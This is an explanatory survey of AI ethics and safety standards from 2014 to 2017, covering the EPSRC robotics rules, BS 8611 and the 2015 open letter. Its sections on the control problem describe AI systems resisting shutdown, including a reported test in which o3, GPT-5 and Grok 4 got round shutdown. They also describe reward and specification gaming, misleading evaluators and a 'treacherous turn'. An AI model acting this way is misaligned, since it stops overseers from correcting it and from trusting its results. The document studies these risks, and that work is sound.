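# Ethical and Safety Design Standards Proposed for Artificial Intelligence, 2014 to 2017

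## What was proposed, and what the control problem is

Between 2014 and early 2017, engineers, researchers, companies and governments began to write down how people should design artificial intelligence (AI) so that it would be safe and ethically acceptable. They had little earlier work to build on. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), whose compiler asks readers to report omissions, lists only three entries from before 2014: Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a 2009 response to them by two academics, and five rules that experts drafted for a British research council in 2010. The new documents ranged from a numbered British standard to an open letter with a list of research priorities. Most of them dealt with privacy, fairness, deception and accidents. A few also dealt with the more distant problem of how people could keep control of machines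 more capable than themselves.

### Principles, standards, certificates and laws

Rules for toothbrushes illustrate how these kinds of document differ. "A toothbrush should not injure anyone" is a principle, a general statement of what a product or its maker should do, with no test of compliance. ISO 20126 is a technical standard, in which a standards body sets out requirements for manual toothbrushes that an engineer can follow. The American Dental Association's seal belongs to a certification scheme, in which someone other than the maker checks the product against stated criteria. Consumer-safety law forbids shops from selling dangerous toothbrushes, even those with a seal, and the state can punish violations.

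Unlike the law, which binds everyone, standards are usually voluntary, but Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, lists four ways they can gain force. A licensing authority can require compliance before a system may operate. A government can make compliance a condition of a purchase contract. Customers may prefer products that comply, and professional bodies can press their members to behave ethically. The first two can shut a firm out of a market, while the other two depend on how much buyers and employers care.

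Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, advocates standards and chaired the working group that drafted one on transparency for IEEE, the international engineers' association. He argues that every standard rests on some principle, even the one for Wi-Fi, where the principle is the benefit of devices working together. He reserves the term "explicit ethical standard" for one that addresses a stated ethical concern and aims to remove the harm, reduce it or at least draw attention to it. The distinction matters because, in Winfield's words, "principles are not practice", and a company can endorse a principle without changing anything it does.

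Winfield surveyed ten sets of principles in December 2017 and found that their content was much the same. Robots and AI should do no harm, be free of bias and deception, respect rights and privacy, and be transparent and dependable, and humans should remain responsible. His summary does not cover machines that their owners are unable to switch off, a worry that had a separate history.

### Why concern rose in 2014

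The technical cause was deep learning, the training of many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the article behind an open letter of January 2015, lists the field's recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. It adds that once a technique has commercial value, even a small improvement is worth a large sum, which draws in more research spending. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Each of these systems did one kind of task, and nobody had artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability.

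Some people were trying to build it, though, and they now had rich backers. On 27 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, the British start-up that later made AlphaGo. The AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

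That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. The title is his word for an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and that it would not share human aims unless someone had given it those aims. Its builders would therefore have to solve the control problem beforehand. He sorted the possible remedies into limits on what a system can do and ways of shaping what it tries to do. Much of the argument was already several years old, but the book brought it to readers outside a small circle of specialists.

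### The long-run control problem

The long-run control problem is how to keep AI systems doing what people want, and correct them when they do not, once they match or exceed human ability. The case for taking it seriously has three steps, none of which assumes a conscious or hostile machine.

The control problem begins with an ordinary engineering difficulty, that of stating an objective correctly. A specification error is a stated objective that a system can satisfy while doing something its designers did not want. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that gives out a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby personal computers. It met the test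 but was useless as an oscillator anywhere else. More capable systems can search more widely, so they are more likely to find such solutions, and the goals people give them are harder to put into words than "produce a signal".

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such errors grow into catastrophes. In 2015 people mostly pictured an objective as a formula that a programmer had to write, whereas language models take instructions in ordinary words and respond to much that the words leave out. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about its own conduct is weak evidence of what it would do, and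 training has its own specification errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Some things are useful to a capable system whatever its objective. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in 2008, which argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot that chooses its actions by how many games they will win. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. It also has a reason to take over other machines, since more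 computing power means better chess. The claim was contested from the start. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls audience members standing up at his lectures, red in the face, to object.

Soares and colleagues give the calculation in general form, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the robot expects 100 wins if it keeps running and none if it is off, and the chance that its owners will switch it off is one half. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 50 wins. Suppose that tampering with the switch would take up the time it needs to win two games, but cut the chance of shutdown to one in ten. It could then expect nine tenths of 98 wins, or about 88, so tampering is better for its goal. The same calculation applies to goals other than chess. A reward for shutting down on command does not easily fix this, because the system still has a reason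 to block the switch if the reward is too small, and has a reason to provoke somebody into using it if the reward is too large.

Aims of this kind, which help with almost any final goal, are called instrumental subgoals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Giving a system a modest goal does not remove the danger, because a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it did not have to give up anything it valued more. Bostrom also argues that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, since more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

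Bostrom attached conditions that later retellings often drop. A system with poor technology or strong rivals may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. It may even have reason to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible. Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, this does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Whether AI systems seek power in this way therefore depends on whether they have such competing values and give them enough weight, which leads back to the difficulty of stating objectives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the claim that agents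 tend to pursue power and found some truth in it. He also found that it often predicts little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The argument is therefore better as a warning to designers that they cannot assume a system will be indifferent to its off switch than as a forecast of what any particular system will do.

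If both steps hold, AI systems will be hardest to correct when correction matters most. Soares and colleagues point out that when somebody found a bug in an AI system in 2015, they could simply stop the system and change it. This becomes a problem once a system can consider disabling its shutdown code, misleading its programmers or making a copy of itself that has no shutdown button. Bostrom's book calls the worst version the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops cooperating once nobody can correct it. Good behaviour in early tests would then be poor evidence about later behaviour. Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown.

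Some of this can now be tested on advanced systems, which was not possible in 2015. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake, and that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Both points are fair, but if the argument is right, systems that cannot yet stop anyone from repairing them should also be easy to repair, so the result does little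 to settle the dispute.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 such studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They meant this as a judgment of the evidence, not a probability. They mainly objected that no study came close enough to real-world use. Their restraint is more telling because three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on this risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers have to assess four systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still includes specification, verification and loss-of-control risk among its research topics.

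### Six questions for comparing the documents

How far a document deals with long-run control comes out in the answers to six questions.

1. Does it offer a way to get a system's objective right? Many texts call for value alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour should agree with human values. That names the aim. A method for reaching it, or at least a research programme, is a fuller answer.
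2. Must the system accept correction and shutdown? Industrial robots have long had emergency stops. The harder requirement is that the system should have no reason to defeat the stop.
3. Must people be able to understand or check the system? With an ordinary robot this helps to explain accidents. With a very capable one it may be the only way to tell sound goals from good behaviour under observation.
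4. Does it cover self-improvement or sudden gains in ability? An expert panel of 2008 and 2009 was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves again and again, but it still wanted more research on the idea, as Russell and colleagues report.
5. Does it cover competition between developers? Safeguards cost time and money, and a firm that fears losing a race has a motive to cut them.
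6. Does it settle who checks, and what follows from a breach? For a law the answer is usually a regulator and a court, and for a principle it is often nobody.

A "no" is not always a fault. There was little reason to discuss self-improvement in a guide for makers of care robots, unlike in work about superintelligence.

### The seven cases by date

- **January 2014 to September 2016:** Companies make promises of their own, from Google's ethics board to the Partnership on AI, an industry body.
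- **January 2015:** AI researchers publish an open letter on robust and beneficial AI, together with a list of research priorities.
- **April 2016:** The British Standards Institution publishes BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots.
- **2016 to early 2017:** Officials and legislators in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo put forward reports and proposals.
- **December 2016:** IEEE publishes the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*.
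- **December 2016:** A committee's chapter in that draft, on general and superintelligent AI, takes on long-run control directly and so counts as a case of its own.
- **January 2017:** Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agree on 23 principles for AI.

The Asilomar text is the latest of the major statements here, but it is closely tied to the work of the preceding three years. The Future of Life Institute organised both the Asilomar conference and the one behind the 2015 letter, and the IEEE draft had come out only weeks before the participants met. The text also came at the start of a much busier year. Seven of the ten sets of principles Winfield counted in December 2017 had appeared in the previous twelve months.

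## The British rules for robots and the standard BS 8611

The five British rules for robots came out of a retreat on robots in the real world in September 2010. Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, but had not asked them for rules. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day drafting. The funders worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, so some of the text is about public relations, including a promise to contact journalists who print erroneous stories.

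### Asimov's laws rewritten for people

Under Asimov's three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Boden, Bryson and colleagues rejected these laws in *Principles of Robotics* (2016), the formal publication of a text that had been online since 2011. They argued that a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and that Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. Their main objection was that the laws address robots as if they were people, whereas any real law has to bind the humans who design and use them. They wrote each of their own rules twice, once in semi-legal language and once for the general public.

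| Rule | Semi-legal version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. | Do not design robots as weapons, except for national security. |
| 2 | Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing laws and fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. | Design and operate robots to comply with the law, including on privacy. |
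| 3 | Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security. | Make robots safe and secure, like other products. |
| 4 | Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not make them deceptive so as to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. | Do not exploit vulnerable users with an illusion of emotions and intent. |
| 5 | Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it. | Anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. |

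All five rules rest on the claim that robots are "simply tools of various kinds", though very special ones, and that only humans can be responsible. When a robot breaks the law, responsibility must lie with one or more of the people who designed, made, owned or used it.

Bryson explains the first three rules as corrections of Asimov. A tool cannot commit murder, so the first rule forbids people from building tools for murder. Most of those present would have liked to forbid military robots too, but armies already had them, and the group feared that a rule everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence. The second rule replaces obedience with compliance with ordinary law. The third replaces a robot's self-protection with the protection of people from badly made robots, and the group removed a phrase that would have let owners give a robot the means of "self defence". The commentary mentions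 off-switches once, as one way for designers to respect rules such as privacy.

The fourth rule gave the drafters the most trouble. They accepted that a robot toy might comfort someone who could not keep a pet, but they feared that a manufacturer would then claim the toy had needs and charge users to meet them. Users should always be able to "lift the curtain", perhaps by looking the robot up in a register. For the fifth rule, the drafters had in mind the British car register, which records a keeper for every car, whereas cat owners do not have to register.

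### From rules to a risk assessment

The five EPSRC rules did not include a method for applying them to a particular robot. The British Standards Institution (BSI) supplied one in April 2016 with BS 8611, which incorporates the rules. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* lists engineers, safety experts, scientists, ethicists and philosophers among those who wrote the standard. Winfield, who helped write the 2010 rules, thinks BS 8611 is almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics.

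The method comes from safety engineering, where a designer lists what could cause harm, judges how likely and how serious the harm is, and then reduces it. BS 8611 widens the idea of harm to include ethical harm. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) reports that the standard defines this as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, such as deception. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

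The guide centres on a table of 20 hazards in four groups, which are societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes loss of trust, deception, invasion of privacy, addiction and unemployment. For each hazard, the table lists the risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way to check that the mitigation works. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) reproduces one row. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. This is a kind of control problem in which the danger comes from a robot obeying the wrong person. The mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, and the comment adds that the robot should be able to reach a safe state. The checks are software verification and expert guidance.

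Designers should first try to remove a hazard from the design. If that is impracticable, they add safeguards, and they also provide markings and manuals, bearing in mind that some users will be unable to read or hear a warning. The remaining ethical risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and no higher than if a human operator performed the same action. Even a mistaken perception of harm counts, since fear and stress are harms too. The six suggested checks are user validation, software verification, expert guidance, compliance tests, a legal assessment, and an assessment of economic and social effects.

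### An illustration: the robot that seems fond of its user

A hypothetical care robot lives with an elderly woman, reminds her to take her tablets and chats with her. It often greets her with "I missed you", and after some weeks she believes it is fond of her.

The design team first identifies the hazards, which include deception and anthropomorphization (attributing human qualities to a machine). The team then works out what harm could follow. The woman may confide things that she would not want the manufacturer to store. She may turn away visitors because she prefers being with the robot, pay for upgrades that she thinks it wants, or grieve when the company takes it back.

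Next the team rates the risk. For a hypothetical talking teddy bear, Winfield and Winkle gave a medium rating to the risk that a child would believe the toy had feelings for her, and a high rating to the risk that she would not know when her parents were listening through it. The team might reasonably rate the risk as high for a lonely adult who spends all day with the robot. The comparison with a human operator is less helpful here than it would be for lifting a patient. A human carer who says "I missed you" may mean it or may only be polite, and few people would call the politeness an ethical failing.

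To reduce the risk, the team removes phrases that imply feelings, as Winfield and Winkle proposed for the bear. "I'm so pleased you took your tablets" becomes "Your daughter will be pleased". The robot also occasionally says that it is a machine, and the company stops advertising upgrades through it. BS 8611 suggests checking the result through user validation and expert guidance. The team could lend the robot to a dozen people for two months and have a psychologist ask whether they think the robot would miss them. If most say yes, the phrases were not the main cause, and the team has to reconsider the robot's voice, face or amount of chat.

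*Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies that bear on whether the woman in the illustration would be better off with the colder robot. In the first, people did more repetitions with a robot exercise coach when it feigned concern for them or claimed to share their tastes, and only 3 of the 52 who met these versions found the behaviour unacceptable. In the second, 121 people watched videos of three versions. Of these people, 67 found the one that spoke as if it had feelings the most motivating, while 41 chose one that was open about being a machine. The researchers concluded that users should be able to adjust how human the robot seems. But they had recruited only adults who were not vulnerable, and many of these said they knew that a robot has no feelings, whereas the woman in the illustration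 does not know this.

The guide also never defines deception, as Winkle and colleagues point out, so each team has to choose its own definition. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) would count human-like design as deception when it includes claims of agency or selfhood, even if the designer did not intend to deceive. Under that definition, designers would have to remove the line "I missed you" whether or not the user believes it.

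### The limits of guidance

According to its foreword, BS 8611 offers guidance and recommendations, and nobody may quote it as a specification or claim to comply with it. This rules out most of the ways a voluntary standard can gain force. A licensing authority, for example, can't require compliance with it. A hospital could ask a supplier for its ethical risk assessment, but would have to judge the quality of the assessment itself.

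That judgement is difficult. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust. The list of hazards in BS 8611 is also incomplete. In assessing their teddy bear, they found several that it lacked, including weak security and the absence of data logs for investigating accidents. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) considered a home robot that offers to set up a video call when it judges that its user is lonely. They found many hazards that were on the list and some that were not, including the risk that the user might begin to doubt her own feelings because the robot kept getting them wrong. The five authors were the only participants, so the exercise shows that the list has gaps but not how many.

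Even so, an assessment can change a design. For the fictional bear, Winfield and Winkle decided that parents would come to rely too heavily on its child-minding function, and recommended removing that function. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, applied BS 8611 to a real project, a robot for holding and turning bedridden patients. Six years after the standard came out, they knew of no earlier published account of its use in nursing. They held focus groups with 16 nurses and interviewed four patients and four relatives. Nurses feared injuries and extra work, and one patient disliked the idea of being moved by "such a soulless being". The team entered the ethical risks in the same risk analysis as the physical ones, so the engineers saw both. The team had to devise the consultation itself because BS 8611 does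 not describe how to involve the people affected.

A second edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaced the first on 27 March 2023. BSI updated the table of hazards and clauses 5 and 7 to help users identify ethical risks better. In the first edition, these clauses contained the guidelines that drew on the EPSRC rules and the advice on verification. In the project notice, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI attributes the revision to the arrival of new types of robot and warns that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario. The new edition still offers only guidance, and only on robots, although BSI had acknowledged in the 2016 foreword that "non-embodied autonomous systems", which include chatbots, were a gap.

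### Are robots just tools?

Bryson defends the view of robots as tools mainly because it keeps the blame on people. The academics at the retreat agreed almost unanimously that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, because people readily see themselves in machines. A company or a government could exploit this by presenting the robot as the responsible party. If you find a car in your living room wall, she argues, you can trace its owner through the number plate, and the same should hold for a robot. She also argues that since people make and own robots, and owning a person is wrong, nobody should build a robot that is a person. She says that the EPSRC rules do not go that far. Her argument is about what people ought to build, so the possibility of a person-like robot does not refute it.

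Much of the published criticism appeared in 2017 in the journal *Connection Science*. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, drew the five rules as a diagram and concluded that they overlap and may well be insufficient. For example, rule 3 says products should be safe, but rule 2 concerns existing law, which already requires this. The overlap does little harm. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, went further and judged that the rules had not lasted because the workshop began with an inadequate idea of what it is to be human. The claim that they had not lasted is hard to reconcile with BS 8611, which had brought them into engineering guidance in 2016.

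Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised a more practical difficulty, which is that a robot's safety depends on its task, and the task may be hard to define in a complex setting. A little flattery from the care robot is useful if its job is to get the woman to take her tablets on time, but a fault if its job is to support her independence.

Prescott (2017) attacked the tool view most directly, in *Robots are not just tools*. He agreed that most robots were little more than tools, but expected new kinds of entity that would combine some properties of tools with psychological capacities. He thought the rules assumed too easily that we know the limits of future robots. Bryson had already answered part of this objection, writing that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, telling users about its changed nature would still satisfy the transparency rule.

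Neither side's answer settles whether people can control such a machine. Omohundro's chess robot could legally be a tool, and its goal could still lead it to resist being switched off. Treating the robot as a tool identifies who must pay for the damage, which gives makers a motive to be careful but no way to predict what the machine will do.

### Robots that learn

Boden and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They wrote that designers must sometimes think ahead because robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make robots do things their designers did not foresee. They again answered that some human is always responsible. But a risk assessment only works if somebody can list the risks. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that hazard analysis in general suits systems whose possible problems are known and fixed. It runs into severe difficulties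 once a system goes on learning in use, because its makers no longer know what behaviours it will have.

BS 8611 sorts robot learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. Two identical robots may learn different things and come to pose different risks, so designers and operators should have the means to identify such changes in each robot. BSI warns that autonomous systems are prone to do the unexpected, so verification must cover why a system made a decision as well as what it did. It also describes an optional "ethical verification system", separate from the main controls, that would monitor the robot's actions for their ethical outcomes. A robot might have several of these, such as one for privacy and another for the environment, and somebody would then have to decide what happens when they conflict.

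The care robot shows how a learning system could exceed its remit even when all its parts work. Suppose the company lets it learn which phrases get the woman to take her tablets. The team has deleted "I missed you", but after three months the robot has found that "I worry about you" works even better. That is a specification error, and the assessment made before launch no longer describes the robot in her home. An operator who follows BSI's advice could notice the change, and a separate monitor might block the phrase if somebody had thought to include it. Both measures assume that people can recognise the new behaviour as a problem and change the robot, which is a fair assumption for a tablet dispenser.

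*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, lists changes that result from learning among the sources of risk, and states that any safety claim must specify who or what can reject or replace a robot's action. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, apply the 2023 edition of BS 8611 to swarms, large groups of simple robots whose collective behaviour emerges from local interactions. Emergent behaviour is a fault in most machines, but swarms are designed to produce it. They find that the BSI procedure still works if the team assesses the swarm as a whole as well as each robot in it. They also call for human monitoring and, where necessary, intervention. Designers have to build these in because the procedure cannot predict everything the swarm will do.

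## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

The 2015 open letter, which grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico, called for research into methods of verifying the reasons for decisions made by systems that learn. Such methods still barely existed a year later, when BSI advised designers to verify the reasons for a robot's decisions.

### The conference and the letter

The Future of Life Institute held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four themes in the programme: the economy, the law, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the intelligence explosion, which the organisers billed as "science or fiction?". DeepMind's three founders sat on the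 organising committee with researchers from Google, Microsoft and several universities. To encourage candour, the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

The letter followed on 11 January with over 70 initial signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, reported that three people drafted the letter and the attached research priorities: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute; and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford. The letter soon had more than 5,000 signatures and now has 11,251.

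The signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bostrom, Omohundro and Margaret Boden, who helped draft the EPSRC rules, also signed. The signatories disagreed widely about the control problem, but signing committed them to little. In a few paragraphs, Russell and colleagues recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", leaving the discussion of superintelligence to the attached document.

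### The grants

Musk backed the letter with $10 million for a research programme, a gift CSER (2015) announced on 15 January. The Future of Life Institute planned to award $6 million in the first round and received nearly 300 applications. The American funder Open Philanthropy judged that this would leave good proposals without money, and added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute named 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). It kept $4 million for whichever areas came to look most promising. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower final figure, $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

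Three of the projects were about systems that learn people's preferences by watching them. Others dealt with superintelligent systems, AI that explains its decisions, and human control of weapons. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began. The grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, though these counts don't measure progress on safety. The reviewers had become more worried that researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway. They also found that many projects ran on about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. The letter may have had more influence through another funder, the US National Science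 Foundation. Open Philanthropy understood that an official there contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

### Why a research agenda comes before a standard

A standard can usefully require only what engineers know how to do and somebody can check. In 2015 nobody could show that a learning system would keep to its purpose in unfamiliar surroundings, so requiring this would have achieved nothing. Russell, Tegmark and Dewey listed the research that would have to be done first.

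Russell and colleagues also suggest judging AI policies by criteria that include whether anyone can verify and enforce compliance. They ask how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, costly property damage, and whether such trade-offs should be "the subject of national standards". Their agenda placed no duties on AI developers. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, two signatories, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, write that researchers should study whether people could lose control of AI systems, and that if the risk proves significant, the field must develop and adopt safety practices.

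### Verification, validity, security and control

The near-term half of the paper covers jobs, markets and the law, then computer science. Russell and colleagues group the ways a system can fail into four research areas. For three of them, they give a question an engineer might ask. The right-hand column applies each area to a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Area | Question | For a robot vacuum cleaner |
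|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Does the software meet its specification? |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Does a robot that meets the specification leave the house clean? |
| Security | How can designers prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people? | Can a burglar take over its camera? |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Can the owner stop it and change its instructions? |

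Verification had made progress with ordinary software. Programmers had mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against a formal specification. AI developers could build on such verified software, and if they divided a system into separate modules, they might combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. But an ordinary program runs on a machine whose workings are fixed and known, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. Verification is harder still for systems that learn, because the existing guarantees for learning algorithms mostly assumed unrealistic conditions and even then needed impractically large amounts of data.

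A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ". For example, φ might be "the floor is dry" and ψ might be "the robot always stops before the edge of the stairs". An engineer might prove this theorem from the robot's speed, brakes and sensors. Even with a sound proof, the robot could fail in two ways. If somebody spills water, φ is false, and the robot may slide over the edge. The robot may also satisfy ψ but still behave badly, for instance by stopping before the stairs in a place where people trip over it.

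### The robot that collects the same dirt again

The second kind of failure is a specification error, like the oscillator that picked up radio signals. Russell and colleagues give an example from Russell's textbook in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt, and the robot picks up 10 grams a minute and has an hour. If it cleans the room once, it finishes in 10 minutes with a score of 100 grams and can gain nothing in the remaining 50 minutes. If it instead takes one minute after each cleaning to tip the dirt back onto the floor, each round takes 11 minutes and adds 100 grams to the score. After five rounds, or 55 minutes, the score is 500 grams. In the last five minutes the robot picks up another 50 grams, for a total of 550.

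| | Cleans once | Cleans and dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected in an hour | 100 g | 550 g |
| Dirt on the floor at the end | 0 g | 50 g |

The dumping robot scores five and a half times as much and leaves half the dirt on the floor. Verification would not catch this, because the robot meets its specification. The paper's remedy is to score the cleanliness of the floor instead of the dirt collected, which gives the first robot the higher score. But the robot still needs some way to measure cleanliness, and if it relies on a camera, it might score as well by covering the lens as by cleaning.

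Software engineers knew the general problem well, and often found it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. A mathematical proof cannot eliminate the problem either, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to good results requires a formal definition of "good results", and that definition could contain the same kind of mistake.

Security and control receive less space in this half. Russell and colleagues expected attackers to use AI as well as target it, and they warned that verified software is only as secure as the assumptions behind the proof. Their discussion of control is mainly about vehicles and weapons, where a person may have to take over from the machine. Dietterich and Horvitz illustrate the difficulty of doing so with airline accidents that followed when pilots took over from the autopilot without clearly understanding what the aircraft was doing.

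### The same four areas for very capable systems

Part II of the paper covers systems that could learn about as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It discusses the same four areas, and the problems are harder in each.

Systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times, pose a new difficulty for verification. Suppose such a system accepts a change only if it can prove that the changed version will be safe. The new version will also act on what it can prove, so the old version must show that the new one's rules of proof are reliable, since contradictory rules could be used to prove any action "safe". But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the old version cannot prove that a successor with the same rules is reliable. It could do so for a successor with weaker rules, but each later successor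 would then need weaker rules still. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem, or whether other verification methods would have similar problems.

The grant programme funded two opposite responses to the logical problem. One project set out to program toy agents that used partial solutions previously worked out only on paper. In the other, researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA gave up on advance proof and proposed systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that hold up in experience. This approach avoids Gödel's obstacle, but tests might not reveal a treacherous turn.

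Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything people care about. Russell and colleagues consider giving a system the whole body of law as its objective. Even a literal rendering was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would have worked badly, because legislators expect the people who apply the law to share their background values and interpret it flexibly. If a system is instead rewarded for good results, a capable one may learn to manipulate the reward signal, as with the covered lens. The paper therefore favours research on systems that acquire values as they run. One candidate was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what that person wants. A vacuum cleaner that saw its owner carry dirt to the outside bin could infer that the dirt should leave the house. But the method assumes that the person acts more or less rationally, so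 the vacuum cleaner could also wrongly infer that an owner who drops crumbs on the carpet wants them there.

In case these efforts fail, Russell and colleagues suggest research on "containers" for AI systems that might do harm in less controlled surroundings. Security would then also include defending against attacks by the system inside the container. If no container can hold every possible system, it may help to design a system and its container together.

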